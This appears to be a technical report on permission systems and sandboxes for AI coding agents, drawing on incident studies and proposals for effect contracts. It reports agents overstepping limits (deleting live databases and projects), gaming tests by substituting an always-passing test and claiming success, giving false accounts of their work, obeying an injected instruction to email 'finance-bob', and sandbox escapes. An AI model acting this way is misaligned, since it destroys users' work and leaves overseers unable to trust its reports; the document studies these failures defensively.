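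The script had a bug that a careful programmer could have written. The usual permission categories could not have separated the 7,332 wanted deletions from the 48,218 unwanted ones. A check on the files' real location could have, provided that the live project lay outside the folders where the agent was allowed to write. The mistake is less likely on Linux, where the standard `rm -r` removes symbolic links without following them. But Linux also has bind mounts, which make one folder appear inside another, and `rm -r` does go into those. Creating a bind mount normally takes administrator rights, so they are much rarer in a project folder than junctions are on Windows.

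In a smaller case from February 2026, another Reddit user reported that they had asked Codex for a PowerShell script to remove Python's cache folders, and that the script emptied their F: drive, including project files and Docker data (Gizmochina, 2026). The script used backslashes to mark quotation marks as part of the text, but PowerShell passed the command to the older Windows shell, `cmd`, which did not interpret the backslashes that way. A backslash on its own names the top of the current drive, which would explain the result. If that is what happened, a filter that reads the command by PowerShell's rules would identify a different target from the one `cmd` acts on.

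### One settings file, several sandboxes

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, including in WSL2 (the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs a Linux system inside Windows). The same setting can work differently under each mechanism. The table is based on Anthropic's sandboxing documentation and *Choose a sandbox environment*. The table's last two rows cover the sandbox runtime, a separate package that can confine the whole agent, not just its shell commands.

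| Setting or situation | macOS | Linux and WSL2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Mask" a file that contains a password or key | Commands cannot read the file | Commands read a copy with a placeholder in place of the secret |
| Allow local network connections | Commands can reach every service on the machine's local ports | No effect |
| Git over SSH to an allowed host | Fails | Works |
| Built-in ban on changing Git hooks and similar files | Checked at every write, so it covers new folders | List made once at launch; misses projects that the agent creates or downloads later |
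| Permission to write to a path that does not exist yet | No such limit documented | Has no effect |

The ban on changing Git hooks matters because hooks are small programs that Git runs automatically, often outside the sandbox and after the agent has finished. If an agent downloads a second project during a session, the ban covers that project's hooks on macOS but not on Linux, even though the user sees the same settings file on both. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything the session created.

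On Windows without WSL2, Claude Code runs shell commands without a sandbox. By default, it does this even if the settings file turns the sandbox on, but an administrator can prevent it from starting in that case. Anthropic's sandbox runtime has a Windows version, but Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an outside review of release 0.0.65, describes it as an alpha version that can't simply replace the Linux and macOS versions.

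OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why the tools that come with Windows didn't suit an agent. AppContainer, the native sandbox for apps, is designed for programs whose needs are known in advance. Windows also assigns integrity levels to programs and files, and stops programs from writing to files at a higher level. OpenAI could have run Codex at low integrity and given the workspace the same level, but then every other low-integrity program on the computer could have written there.

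The design OpenAI chose relies on access lists, which record who may do what with each file. Codex creates an artificial identity and gives it the rights to write, execute and delete in the workspace. It then runs each command under a restricted token, a record of identity that makes Windows check every write twice. The account must have permission, and so must at least one identity on a short list. That list contains the artificial identity, the current login session and "Everyone", the Windows group that includes all users. If Everyone may write to a folder, a command's writes there therefore pass the second check, even outside the workspace. This is probably why OpenAI's *Windows* warns that the sandbox can't fully protect such folders.

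Codex on Windows also has a stronger and a weaker way to enforce "no network". In the preferred mode, commands run under a separate Windows account whose network access the firewall blocks. Setting this up requires administrator approval, which some companies don't allow. The fallback mode mostly sets variables that send network programs to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because programs can ignore the variables. Codex's developers have since been adding another Windows mechanism, MXC. The two older modes run sandboxed programs on a separate desktop by default, but MXC doesn't, according to the developers' notes as reproduced by Navigara (2026).

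These differences don't make one system's sandbox better in every respect. macOS has the advantage that Seatbelt checks a write when it happens, while Linux has the advantage of placeholder copies of secrets. Windows access lists apply to the file that a path ultimately reaches, so a junction alone wouldn't give a Codex command permission to write outside the workspace.

### What a portable policy would have to state

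The developer's instruction in the September case was to rebuild the test copy and leave the originals alone. To express this on all three systems, a policy would have to identify the originals by the files themselves rather than by path. It would also have to specify whether deleting a link removes the link or what it points to. It would need separate entries for deleting a file, replacing it by renaming another file, and overwriting its contents, since all three can destroy the same work and each system checks them differently.

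Some entries would have no counterpart on other operating systems. A rule against setting programs to start at login has to cover the registry on Windows and certain files on Linux and macOS. A rule against controlling other applications has to cover Apple Events on a Mac. The policy would also need to specify whether it applies to folders created after the session starts, and what happens when the computer can't enforce it. By default, Claude Code continues without the sandbox in that case. Refusing to start is a better default for a policy that is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere, even though it will annoy Windows users.

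Such a policy would be long, and few users would write it by hand. The harness could translate a short instruction into each system's rules, but it would have to report what it couldn't translate. Otherwise, what the permission means would still depend on the computer.

### Virtual machines and containers

Developers could respond to these differences by running the agent in a virtual machine with the same operating system on every computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic describes it as the strongest separation among the options for Claude Code. Anthropic already uses this approach for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Willison's (2026) summary of the company's account, Cowork runs in a full virtual machine on both macOS and Windows.

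Running the agent in a virtual machine removes many of the differences. If the virtual machine runs Linux, the agent's commands follow Linux rules for deletion, naming and links, and the machine has no registry or Apple Events system. In the September case, a virtual machine with its own copy of the project would have contained nothing live to delete.

But users often share a folder from their own computer with the virtual machine or container, so that the agent can work on the real project. Anthropic warns that any setup with a writable project folder still lets the agent modify the code in it. The shared folder also keeps some properties of the computer it comes from. On most Macs, `Config.json` and `config.json` in such a folder are the same file, even for a Linux program. OpenAI advises WSL2 users to keep projects in the Linux part of the disk, partly because Windows folders cause more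 problems with links and permissions. And sharing only the mirror might not have saved the developer's files, because the sharing software might have followed the junctions on the Windows side.

The boundary can also have openings. When a program in WSL2 starts a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request to Windows through a local socket. Claude Code's sandbox can block that request only if the user has installed an optional filter. Inside an unprivileged container, bubblewrap can't set up a fresh `/proc`. Anthropic's workaround reuses the container's `/proc`, which lets sandboxed commands get more information about other processes.

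Some work can't move to Linux. Building iPhone apps requires macOS, and writing Windows drivers requires Windows. A virtual machine for that work would run the same system as before, with the same rules for deletion and links. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, but rejected it because Codex has to work with the user's actual project and tools. Windows Sandbox also isn't available in the Home editions of Windows.

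Even when the agent works on its own copy of the files, someone eventually has to bring the results back, which means creating, replacing and deleting files under the rules of the user's system. If the agent has made both a `Config.json` and a `config.json` in a Linux virtual machine, copying the folder to a Mac can leave the user with only one of them, because macOS ignores case in filenames by default.

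## What follows from a permitted action that its label does not show, and how often does it do harm?

A policy can specify the exact file and operation without capturing the consequence, which depends on what else uses the file. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when changes were forbidden. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. A user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo application. The project's tests recreate a table in a database that also serves the live site, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its work, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 records. In a control version, the agent has the same permissions, but the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half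 of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

### Files that other programs run, obey or copy

A write can be harmless until another program uses the file. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user had spent seven sessions selecting 50 voice samples. The agent edited only the script that generated samples, making it automatically delete the selected ones. The user lost them when the script ran.

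Files can also change what a program does without being run. NVIDIA advises blocking writes outside the workspace, partly because the settings files for Git and the download tool curl contain web addresses, and a changed address can send private data to the wrong server. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that security researchers found ways out of four products' sandboxes. These escapes relied on trusted programs outside the sandbox acting on what the agent had written.

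Synchronisation and backups copy a file's contents to other places. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a Claude Code user whose agent wrote an invisible null byte, a character with the value zero, into a text file. The user noticed days later, when Git began treating the file as binary. By then the damaged version had reached the Git history, a remote copy of the project, a synchronised folder and the backups, so restoring the file from a backup brought the damage back.

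iCloud, like OneDrive, can also keep a synchronised file's contents online and leave only a placeholder on the disk. In another of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Claude Cowork copied placeholders that contained no data and then deleted the originals, which destroyed 110 legal documents. Copying and then deleting is an ordinary way to move files, and each step did what the agent had asked.

Some permitted actions commit the user to something that no file on the computer records. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated other services. Six months later, the developer received a bill for $2,400 for a setup that should have cost about $30.

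### When reading amounts to disclosure

An agent can disclose a secret by reading it and then connecting to the network, as in the build example. A system that checks the two permissions separately doesn't check the combination.

An agent's model usually runs on its provider's servers, and the harness sends it the output of each tool call. In one report, Cursor's agent printed a settings file containing an access token for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, which exposed the token to the model. No attacker was involved, and the sandbox allowed the read by design. Turning off network access for shell commands wouldn't have prevented this, because the harness itself sends the output to the model. For an agent with a remote model, permission to read a file is therefore also permission to send its contents to the model's provider. Many users who accept this for their code probably wouldn't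 accept it for their passwords.

### What cannot be undone

Whether a user can reverse a change depends largely on which copies exist. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to a saved version and discards changes that Git hasn't saved, so the user loses nothing if everything is saved. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Claude Code destroyed two days of unsaved work by running it. In another, Gemini CLI deleted a backup of a project's Git history during a clean-up, and the history survived only because the user's filesystem kept snapshots. A permission system that checks only the command can't distinguish these situations.

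Backup copies don't help with a leaked secret, such as the SSH key in the build example. The user can revoke the key to prevent further use, but may never find out whether anyone had already used it.

### The study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues, led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub's issue trackers, 31 on social media, 25 in product forums, 18 in blog posts and 11 in the US National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

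Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight other products for the remaining 35. A popular product with a public issue tracker will collect more reports, so these counts are not a safety ranking.

Of the 290 reports, the researchers classed 158 as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a working attack. The other 83 were weaknesses, or flaws without demonstrated harm. Some of the 290 reports complained of too much protection, including one from a user of Codex on Windows who had to approve every shell command.

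The researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand and defined categories of impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed the other 190 by hand and refined the definitions as they went.

The table gives their results for the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that didn't contain the information for that row, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

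| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files 44%; deleted them 39%; leaked secrets 17% |
| What did it affect? | The project 58%; system files 15%; the user's other files 14%; secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | Continued as if nothing had gone wrong 68%; apologised 21%; gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%; later 10%; not at all 8% |
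| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%; with substantial effort 29%; only in part 17%; not at all 23% |

A large share of the cases were writes, such as replacing source code with placeholder text or emptying a file, which a permission rule of "edit but never delete" would allow.

Confining agents to the project folder would address the 42% of cases that reached outside it, but Zhong and colleagues note that ordinary work also needs access outside the folder. Programs read the user's settings, and package managers write to shared folders. The other 58% of cases happened inside the project, where a coding agent must be able to write.

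In 40% of the cases where recoverability was known, the user permanently lost something. The 83% who noticed immediately may still have noticed too late. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after the damage.

### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

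Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports. They found that the model contributed to the failure in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review of actions in 105. These numbers overlap because most failures need more than one thing to go wrong. Wrong actions and rigid policies are separate causes that happen to have the same count.

| Role | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Took an action that did not match the user's intent | 130 |
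| Model | Did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Model | Followed instructions that an attacker had planted | 21 |
| Harness | Rules on built-in tools did not bind the shell | 77 |
| Harness | Filters on commands were blind to their effects | 52 |
| Harness | Sandbox did not fit the work | 41 |
| Harness | Policy was too rigid | 130 |
| User | Approved actions automatically | 80 |
| User | Saw a prompt that did not explain the effect | 31 |

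In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive. In 50 it did more than it was asked to. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In 27 the model used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads that character as the user's home folder.

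In 28 reports, the model also lost track of an instruction because the harness dropped it when shortening a long session to fit the model's limited memory. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because the instruction is no longer in its input.

Some ill-fitting sandboxes blocked a test suite or a build. Many harnesses offer to rerun blocked commands without the sandbox, and repeated offers lead users to turn it off.

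Zhong and colleagues describe the same problem with fixed policies in general, which tend to permit too much or too little because what an agent needs depends on the task. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Users also turned off prompts altogether, often because they were tired of answering them.

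Undo features can have the same gap as permissions. *The 290-report study of agent filesystem misuse* counts 22 reports in which a rollback feature tracked only the built-in tools and missed changes made through the shell. This summary of the reports is on the website of YoloFS, a filesystem the researchers built in response to the study.

### Permission gaps and model errors

The study doesn't count how many reports a better permission vocabulary could have prevented, but its numbers allow a rough estimate. The clearest candidates are reports involving rules that did not constrain the shell or filters that did not detect a command's effects. In both cases, the harness restricted a tool or a command's text, but the effect happened anyway. These two causes and ill-fitting sandboxes together account for 147 reports. Allowing for overlap, between 106 and 129 reports involve at least one of the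 first two causes, or roughly two fifths of all reports in the study. Not all of these reports involved harm, and a better vocabulary would have helped only if someone had also written the right rule and the system had enforced it.

Some of these cases were also model errors. One Cursor agent misplaced quotation marks in a command and deleted more than 350 GB from a user's D: drive, even though the user had turned on protection against file deletion and against changes outside the project. A rule that prevented every tool from destroying files outside the project would have blocked the command despite the error.

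A better vocabulary of permissions could also replace some instructions that users now have to trust the model to follow. Yan describes a Gemini CLI user who asked the agent to leave recent files alone, show a list of old unused ones and then delete those. The agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. A commenter pointed out that the unpunctuated request was easy to misread. A permission that depended on a file's age and required a list before deletion would have stopped the agent even if it had misread the request.

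Other errors fall within any reasonable permission. A Cursor agent that couldn't make a test pass replaced it with one that always passes and claimed success. The agent needed permission to edit tests, and a list of its effects would have shown one changed test file, as it would after an honest repair. In another report, Codex replaced 30,000 lines of code with the one addition the user had requested. A limit on how much code an agent may remove could catch that, but it would also interrupt legitimate rewrites.

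Sometimes the rule was right but the software didn't enforce it. A Gemini CLI user wrote rules against deleting Git branches and checked that the program listed all 14 rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. Yan found only three such failures among the 30 episodes. In 17, the control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered. More precise permissions would not help much in those cases unless the product also showed which tools they applied to.

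Wang and colleagues' catalogue covers agent incidents in general, not just those involving files. Of its 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in actual use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The main cause was a wrong target in 23 cases and unchecked authority in 21. Unchecked authority means that an agent took a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit, so it is close to a pure permission gap. A permission helps against a wrong target only if that target lies outside what the agent may touch.

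The researchers also tested whether current models would repeat the mistakes. Across 108 replications, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the original hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was run on 63 of the replications and caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set. It did not repeat the mistake with the iCloud placeholders. Better models can therefore reduce harm without any change to permissions.

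Some apparent model errors come from missing information. When Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98% in the cases where they tried it. The models could evidently avoid the damage once they knew what the action would do.

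### How often does it happen?

The 290 reports can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows the total number of sessions they were drawn from. The reports are also self-selected. People post about an erased drive but rarely about a session that went well, and they can't report a leak they never noticed.

How often reported incidents involve harm also depends on how the reports became public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosures about AI agents. Actual harm occurred in 87 of the 92 safety failures without an attacker, but in only 2 of the 199 flaws reported through responsible disclosure. A catalogue with a larger share of these safety failures will therefore make agents look more harmful. Kumar and colleagues compare the registry to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which also can't measure how often incidents occur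 overall.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Zhong and colleagues give no figure for how often the agent's labels matched their own. The YoloFS website, which seems to use an earlier version of the data, attributes 226 reports to the harness and 55 to filters, while the paper attributes 218 and 52. These differences are small, but even people find causes hard to label. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of recorded sessions, found that two human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

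Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected or objected to the agent, and it found 16,118. In 90.5% of these episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, and nine of those affected the wider project or something outside it, such as a published release.

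That is about one damaging episode in every 15 sessions, and one that was hard to reverse in every 1,900. At that rate, a company running 100 sessions a day would have a hard-to-reverse episode about every three weeks.

Public reports also heavily overrepresent disasters. In the recorded sessions, less than 1% of the damaging episodes were hard to reverse, while 40% of the public cases with known recoverability involved permanent loss. Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar concentration of severe cases on GitHub, where they confirmed 547 safety failures, rated 326 high or critical, and found data loss in 170. The categories differ between the studies, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

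The rate from recorded sessions is probably too low, though. The developers had chosen to make their logs public, and the study counted only problems that they mentioned to the agent, so it would miss a file that a developer quietly restored or a leak that a developer never noticed. The model's severity labels also matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so the total of 11 is rather uncertain. And a session log can't record what happens after the session ends, so the task that led to the $2,400 cloud bill would have looked successful.

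## Can a policy be written in terms of effects before an action runs?

In Wang and colleagues' tests, every model did less harm once a warning named the hazard. A permission system could use the same information without relying on the model. Someone would have to write down what each action can do, and the harness would compare that description with what the user allows. Programming-language researchers began working on a similar problem in the 1980s, because a compiler also needs to know, before code runs, what it can change.

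### Effect systems in programming languages

Most programming languages let a programmer declare what kind of value a function returns, such as a number, but few let the programmer declare what else the function does while it runs, such as overwriting a variable that other functions use. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987) proposed languages in which every expression has both a type, which describes the value it may return, and an effect, which describes the changes it may make. Each effect refers to a region, a part of the program's state. If two functions use different regions, the compiler can safely let them run at the same time.

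Compilers already tried to work out effects by tracing which procedure calls which. Lucassen pointed out that the usual methods fail when a program can store procedures and pass them around like data, because nobody can in general determine in advance which procedure a given line will call. His solution was to have programmers declare effects at certain points in the program. The compiler then infers the rest and checks that everything agrees, instead of estimating the effects.

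Effect systems have rarely been used outside research. In the early 2010s, Rytz, Odersky and Haller reported in *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects* that they had found only one in a widely used industrial language, Java's checked exceptions, which make a function declare certain errors it may raise. They blamed the amount of writing that effect systems require. Anyone who expects users to list the effects of every task they give an agent will face the same problem.

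*ETAS* (2026) applies the idea to agents through a language for writing agents and their tools. In one example, a tool that reads source code declares the effect `Repo.read`, and a separate contract restricts which operations a reviewing agent may request. The same contract applies whether the host makes a change or only does a dry run. But a compiler can check only programs in its own language, and a coding agent runs programs in many languages, including programs it has just written.

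### Effects, grants and contracts

Wei and Xiong's proposal of November 2026 applies the idea to permissions for any agent. They define an effect as a record with four parts: an action, the resource it acts on, any recipients, and any magnitude. The first example in the table is theirs, and the others are illustrations.

| In plain words | Action | Resource | Recipients | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
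| Send the expense summary to Alice | Disclose | The summary | Alice | |
| Buy a train ticket for $40 | Spend | The travel budget | The railway | $40 |
| Empty the build folder | Delete | Files in `build` | | |
| Print a settings file that contains an access token | Disclose | The token | The model's provider | |

A grant is the set of effects an agent is allowed to cause during one task. It can also include conditions, such as an expiry time, a budget or a manager's approval. The user or an organisation issues the grant before the agent starts, and nothing the agent reads during the task can extend it.

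An effect contract lists every effect that a single tool call can have, including effects in other people's systems. Wei and Xiong require it to be an over-approximation, so it may include effects that never happen but must not leave out any that do. The system allows a call only if every effect in its contract is also in the grant, and it refuses a call whose contract is unknown.

In Wang and colleagues' replication of the Replit incident, `make test` wiped records that the live site used. If the agent had been granted permission to write files in the project folder, and the contract for `make test` had listed "delete records in the live database", the system would have refused the call. It could have allowed the same command in the control version, where the tests use a temporary database.

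Wei and Xiong's system also checks the agent's whole plan. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the third quarter's expenses and send the summary to the user's manager, Alice. The assistant could write the summary locally or send the receipts to an online service that writes it. Only the local plan fits the grant, so the system offers it first. If the user wants the online service, they have to approve a specific request for the extra disclosure. The model estimates the effects of its own plan and may get them wrong, so the system checks every call again when the agent makes it.

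### The soundness theorem

Wei and Xiong prove that effects outside the grant cannot occur if three conditions hold:

1. The contract for each call includes every effect the call really has.
2. Every effect passes an enforcement point, which checks the call behind it.
3. The enforcement point allows a call only if the whole contract lies within the grant.

To see why, take any effect that occurs. Some call produced it, and that call's contract includes it, because a contract includes all of its call's effects. An enforcement point checked the call and allowed it, so every effect in the contract, including this one, is also in the grant. In symbols, Effects(*c*) ⊆ κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*, where Effects(*c*) is the set of call *c*'s actual effects, κ(*c*) is its contract, *C* is the set of granted effects, and ⊆ means "is contained in".

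The proof is short and does little more than restate its conditions. The hard part is making those conditions true. The proof is still useful because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A malicious web page might cause the agent to attempt a different call, but it can't forge the digital signatures on the grant and the contracts. Wei and Xiong conclude that text the agent reads can influence which of the permitted effects happen, but can't add to them.

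The theorem doesn't guarantee that the permitted effects are good. The agent that replaced a failing test with one that always passes would have stayed within any permission to edit tests. The theorem also doesn't account for repetition, because a set of effects doesn't record how often each occurs. Under a rule of "spend at most $50", two $40 purchases would each pass. Wei and Xiong therefore add a ledger that reserves money from the task's budget before each purchase, so that total spending can't exceed the budget. Even then, an agent with ten tasks and a $50 budget for each could spend $500, unless the user also has an overall limit.

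### One email, two contracts

One of the receipts in the expense example contains the sentence "also copy finance-bob". The assistant, which can't reliably distinguish a document's text from its user's instructions, tries to send the summary to Bob as well. The grant allows it to disclose the summary only to Alice.

How well the system handles this depends on whether the mail service can supply a contract for the particular call or only a general one for `mail.send`.

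| Attempted call | Contract for this call | Decision | Contract for `mail.send` in general | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to Alice | Discloses the summary to Alice | Allow | Discloses anything to anyone | Refuse |
| Send the summary to Bob | Discloses the summary to Bob | Refuse | Discloses anything to anyone | Refuse |

The general contract is true, and it keeps the summary from Bob. But it also blocks the email that the user asked for, because "anything to anyone" is broader than "the summary to Alice". The user could widen the grant to cover the general contract, but that would recreate the old permission to use `mail.send`, and the summary would also go to Bob.

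The same problem is worse for the shell. An accurate contract for "run a shell command" has to include everything the user's account can do, so a system with only that contract must either refuse all commands or allow all of them.

Even the precise contract requires the system to detect that the message contains the summary. Wei and Xiong attach labels to data and pass them on to anything derived from it. This is straightforward for a program that copies a column of numbers, but a language model's output can draw on anything the model has read in the session. A cautious system would therefore have to treat every later email as if it contained the most sensitive file the model had opened.

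### Why nobody can list exact effects in advance

No analysis can determine the exact effects of every program. If a tool could always tell whether a program will delete a file, someone could use it to find out whether any program that deletes nothing ever finishes. They would add a deletion as the program's last step, and the tool would predict a deletion only if the original program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program finishes. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

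An analysis can still err consistently on the side of caution, reporting every effect that might occur and some that can't, which is what an effect contract needs. This works well for many programs. For example, it is easy to describe the effect of a built-in editing tool that receives a path and a new line of text, provided the harness also checks where the path leads.

The effects of shell commands are hard to predict mostly because the text of a command contains little of the relevant information. The target of `rm -r "$OUT"` depends on the value of a variable. What `make test` does depends on the project's build file, the test code and the address of the database. `npm install` can run code from packages that it downloads only after the check. In the September case, a script that a reader would expect to delete only a mirror reached the live project through junctions on the disk. An analysis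 would have needed both the script and the state of the disk, which could still have changed before the script ran.

A cautious analysis therefore often has to assume that a command can do almost anything, so the system refuses a lot of ordinary work. Checks at run time have more information, but they can also refuse harmless actions. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that tracks where data came from and whether an agent may send it on. The gate refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. It matches pieces of content, so it can have difficulty telling legitimate reuse of a text from a leak. The reports in the previous section showed that users who meet too many refusals tend to switch the protection off.

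### Tool annotations

The most widely available descriptions of effects are already part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use tools provided by other programs, called servers. A server sends the harness a list of its tools, and since March 2025 it has been able to attach four hints about each tool's behaviour.

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumption if it is missing |
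|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

The cautious defaults treat a tool without hints as one that might destroy data and contact unknown parties. This is a very coarse over-approximation of the tool's effects.

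The hints are much weaker than contracts because nobody has to ensure that they are true. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the 28 July specification, requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That version still seems to be current, since Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, were preparing for the next one in November. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, which documents one of the protocol's programming libraries, adds that programs should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

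That may be slightly too strict. If an untrusted server marks a tool as destructive and the harness acts on that hint, the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. Acting on a read-only hint is dangerous, because the server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files.

Trusted hints are also coarse. A tool that runs database queries has the same hints whether the agent uses it to delete a test row or a customer table. A tool that searches email may be safe until the user adds another tool that can publish the search results. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that annotations on one tool can't describe such combinations. The post listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data.

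The post also reported that many servers supply no hints, that harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and that none show the hints in approval prompts. The closest feature in wide use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. The maintainers distinguished hints, which should remain useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, whose value depends on whether they are true. They want contracts enforced elsewhere, for example in the program that runs the tool.

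### Signed manifests

Wei and Xiong propose storing contracts in a registry. Only the organisation that runs a service, or an auditor it authorises, could sign a contract for it. Each contract would name the version of the service it describes, and enforcement points would reject it for any other version. A public log that nobody can edit would record every new or withdrawn contract, so that a signer couldn't secretly give different contracts to different users.

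A signature shows who issued a contract and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contract lists every effect. A careless developer can sign a list that omits one, and someone who steals the signing key can issue false contracts until the key is revoked. In both cases, the theorem's first condition fails without any warning from the system.

*ToolContractGate* (2026) describes a working prototype of such a registry. Its contracts rank a tool's side effects as read-only, write or destructive, and record the permissions a caller needs and the compatible versions. The prototype runs ten checks on each call and returns the strictest result, which can be allow, warn, ask for a review or block. It only produces the decision, so the harness still has to supply reliable information about the call and enforce the result. Its three ranks are also too broad to distinguish the two messages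 in the email example.

Zhou and Zhang, who suggested effect contracts before Wei and Xiong formalized them, discuss how to write and maintain them in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). They would combine program analysis to find the operations a tool could perform, records of past runs to see what it has done, and developers' descriptions to cover services whose code nobody else can inspect. The contract would mark any effect that remains uncertain. They also suggest comparing a tool's code, description and network traffic after each update, because a tool can start sending data to a new recipient without any change to its interface.

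Records of past runs are the riskiest of these sources when used alone. *Contract2Tool* (2026) studies whether software can learn a tool's preconditions and effects from observable evidence. A learned contract can help an agent choose the right tool, but evidence from past runs tends to leave out effects that an effect contract must include. For example, someone who had watched `make test` run a hundred times with a temporary database would have no reason to list the deletion of live records.

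### Code analysis combined with sandboxes

Researchers at Brown University built a prototype that derives descriptions of tools from their code, so that nobody has to trust what developers write about them. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file`. The tool writes text to a file, as described, but it also sends the length of the text to an outside service that collects usage statistics, which the description doesn't mention.

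Before anyone uses the tool, the prototype's analyser searches its code for calls to library functions that write files, open network connections or have other outside effects, and traces which of the tool's inputs can reach them. It produces a short summary called a synopsis. The synopsis for `write_file` has three entries: the path affects a file write, the text affects a file write, and the text affects a network write. The last entry reveals the hidden statistics.

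The analyser can't know which path an agent will supply later, so it has to assume that the tool may write anywhere. Under a rule that allows writes only in the workspace, the harness would then have to refuse every use of `write_file`. The researchers avoid this by having the tool's developer wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox of its own. A call to the tool then proceeds as follows:

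1. The harness compares the synopsis with the policy for the current request and refuses the call if the tool has a forbidden effect outside a sandbox.
2. If the call may go ahead, the harness sends the tool the limits for this call, such as "write only in `~/workspace`".
3. When the tool tries to write, the sandbox sees the real path and stops the write if it lies outside those limits.

Developers might forget a sandbox or ignore the limits, so the analyser also checks that every effect has a sandbox and that no code can alter the limits before they reach it. As in Lucassen's approach, the programmer does some extra work so that the software can verify what it could otherwise only estimate. If the tool runs on someone else's server, a full version of the system would also need proof that the server is running the code the analyser examined.

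The researchers tested the prototype on a real tool server written in Rust. They recorded sessions in three scenarios and replayed them under different protections. Each scenario had a harmless version and a harmful one:

- The agent saves a key in the project folder and adds instructions to a shell configuration file, as requested. In the harmful version it guesses the wrong folder.
- The agent works on code with an honest tool. In the harmful version the code is confidential and the tool secretly reports usage statistics.
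- The agent copies a settings file into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with configurable sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

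Code analysis alone blocked everything harmful, but it refused the legitimate file writes in the first scenario because it couldn't rule out other paths. It also refused every shell command in the third scenario once the secret key was present. Adding the configurable sandboxes let the prototype hide the settings file from the upload while allowing the rest of the project through. The fixed sandbox refused the legitimate change to the shell configuration and didn't stop either network leak.

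These results show that the design can work, but six sessions are too few to tell how often it would fail. The researchers also assumed that the right policy for each request already existed, including the knowledge that a particular file was sensitive. Producing that policy may be the harder part of the problem.

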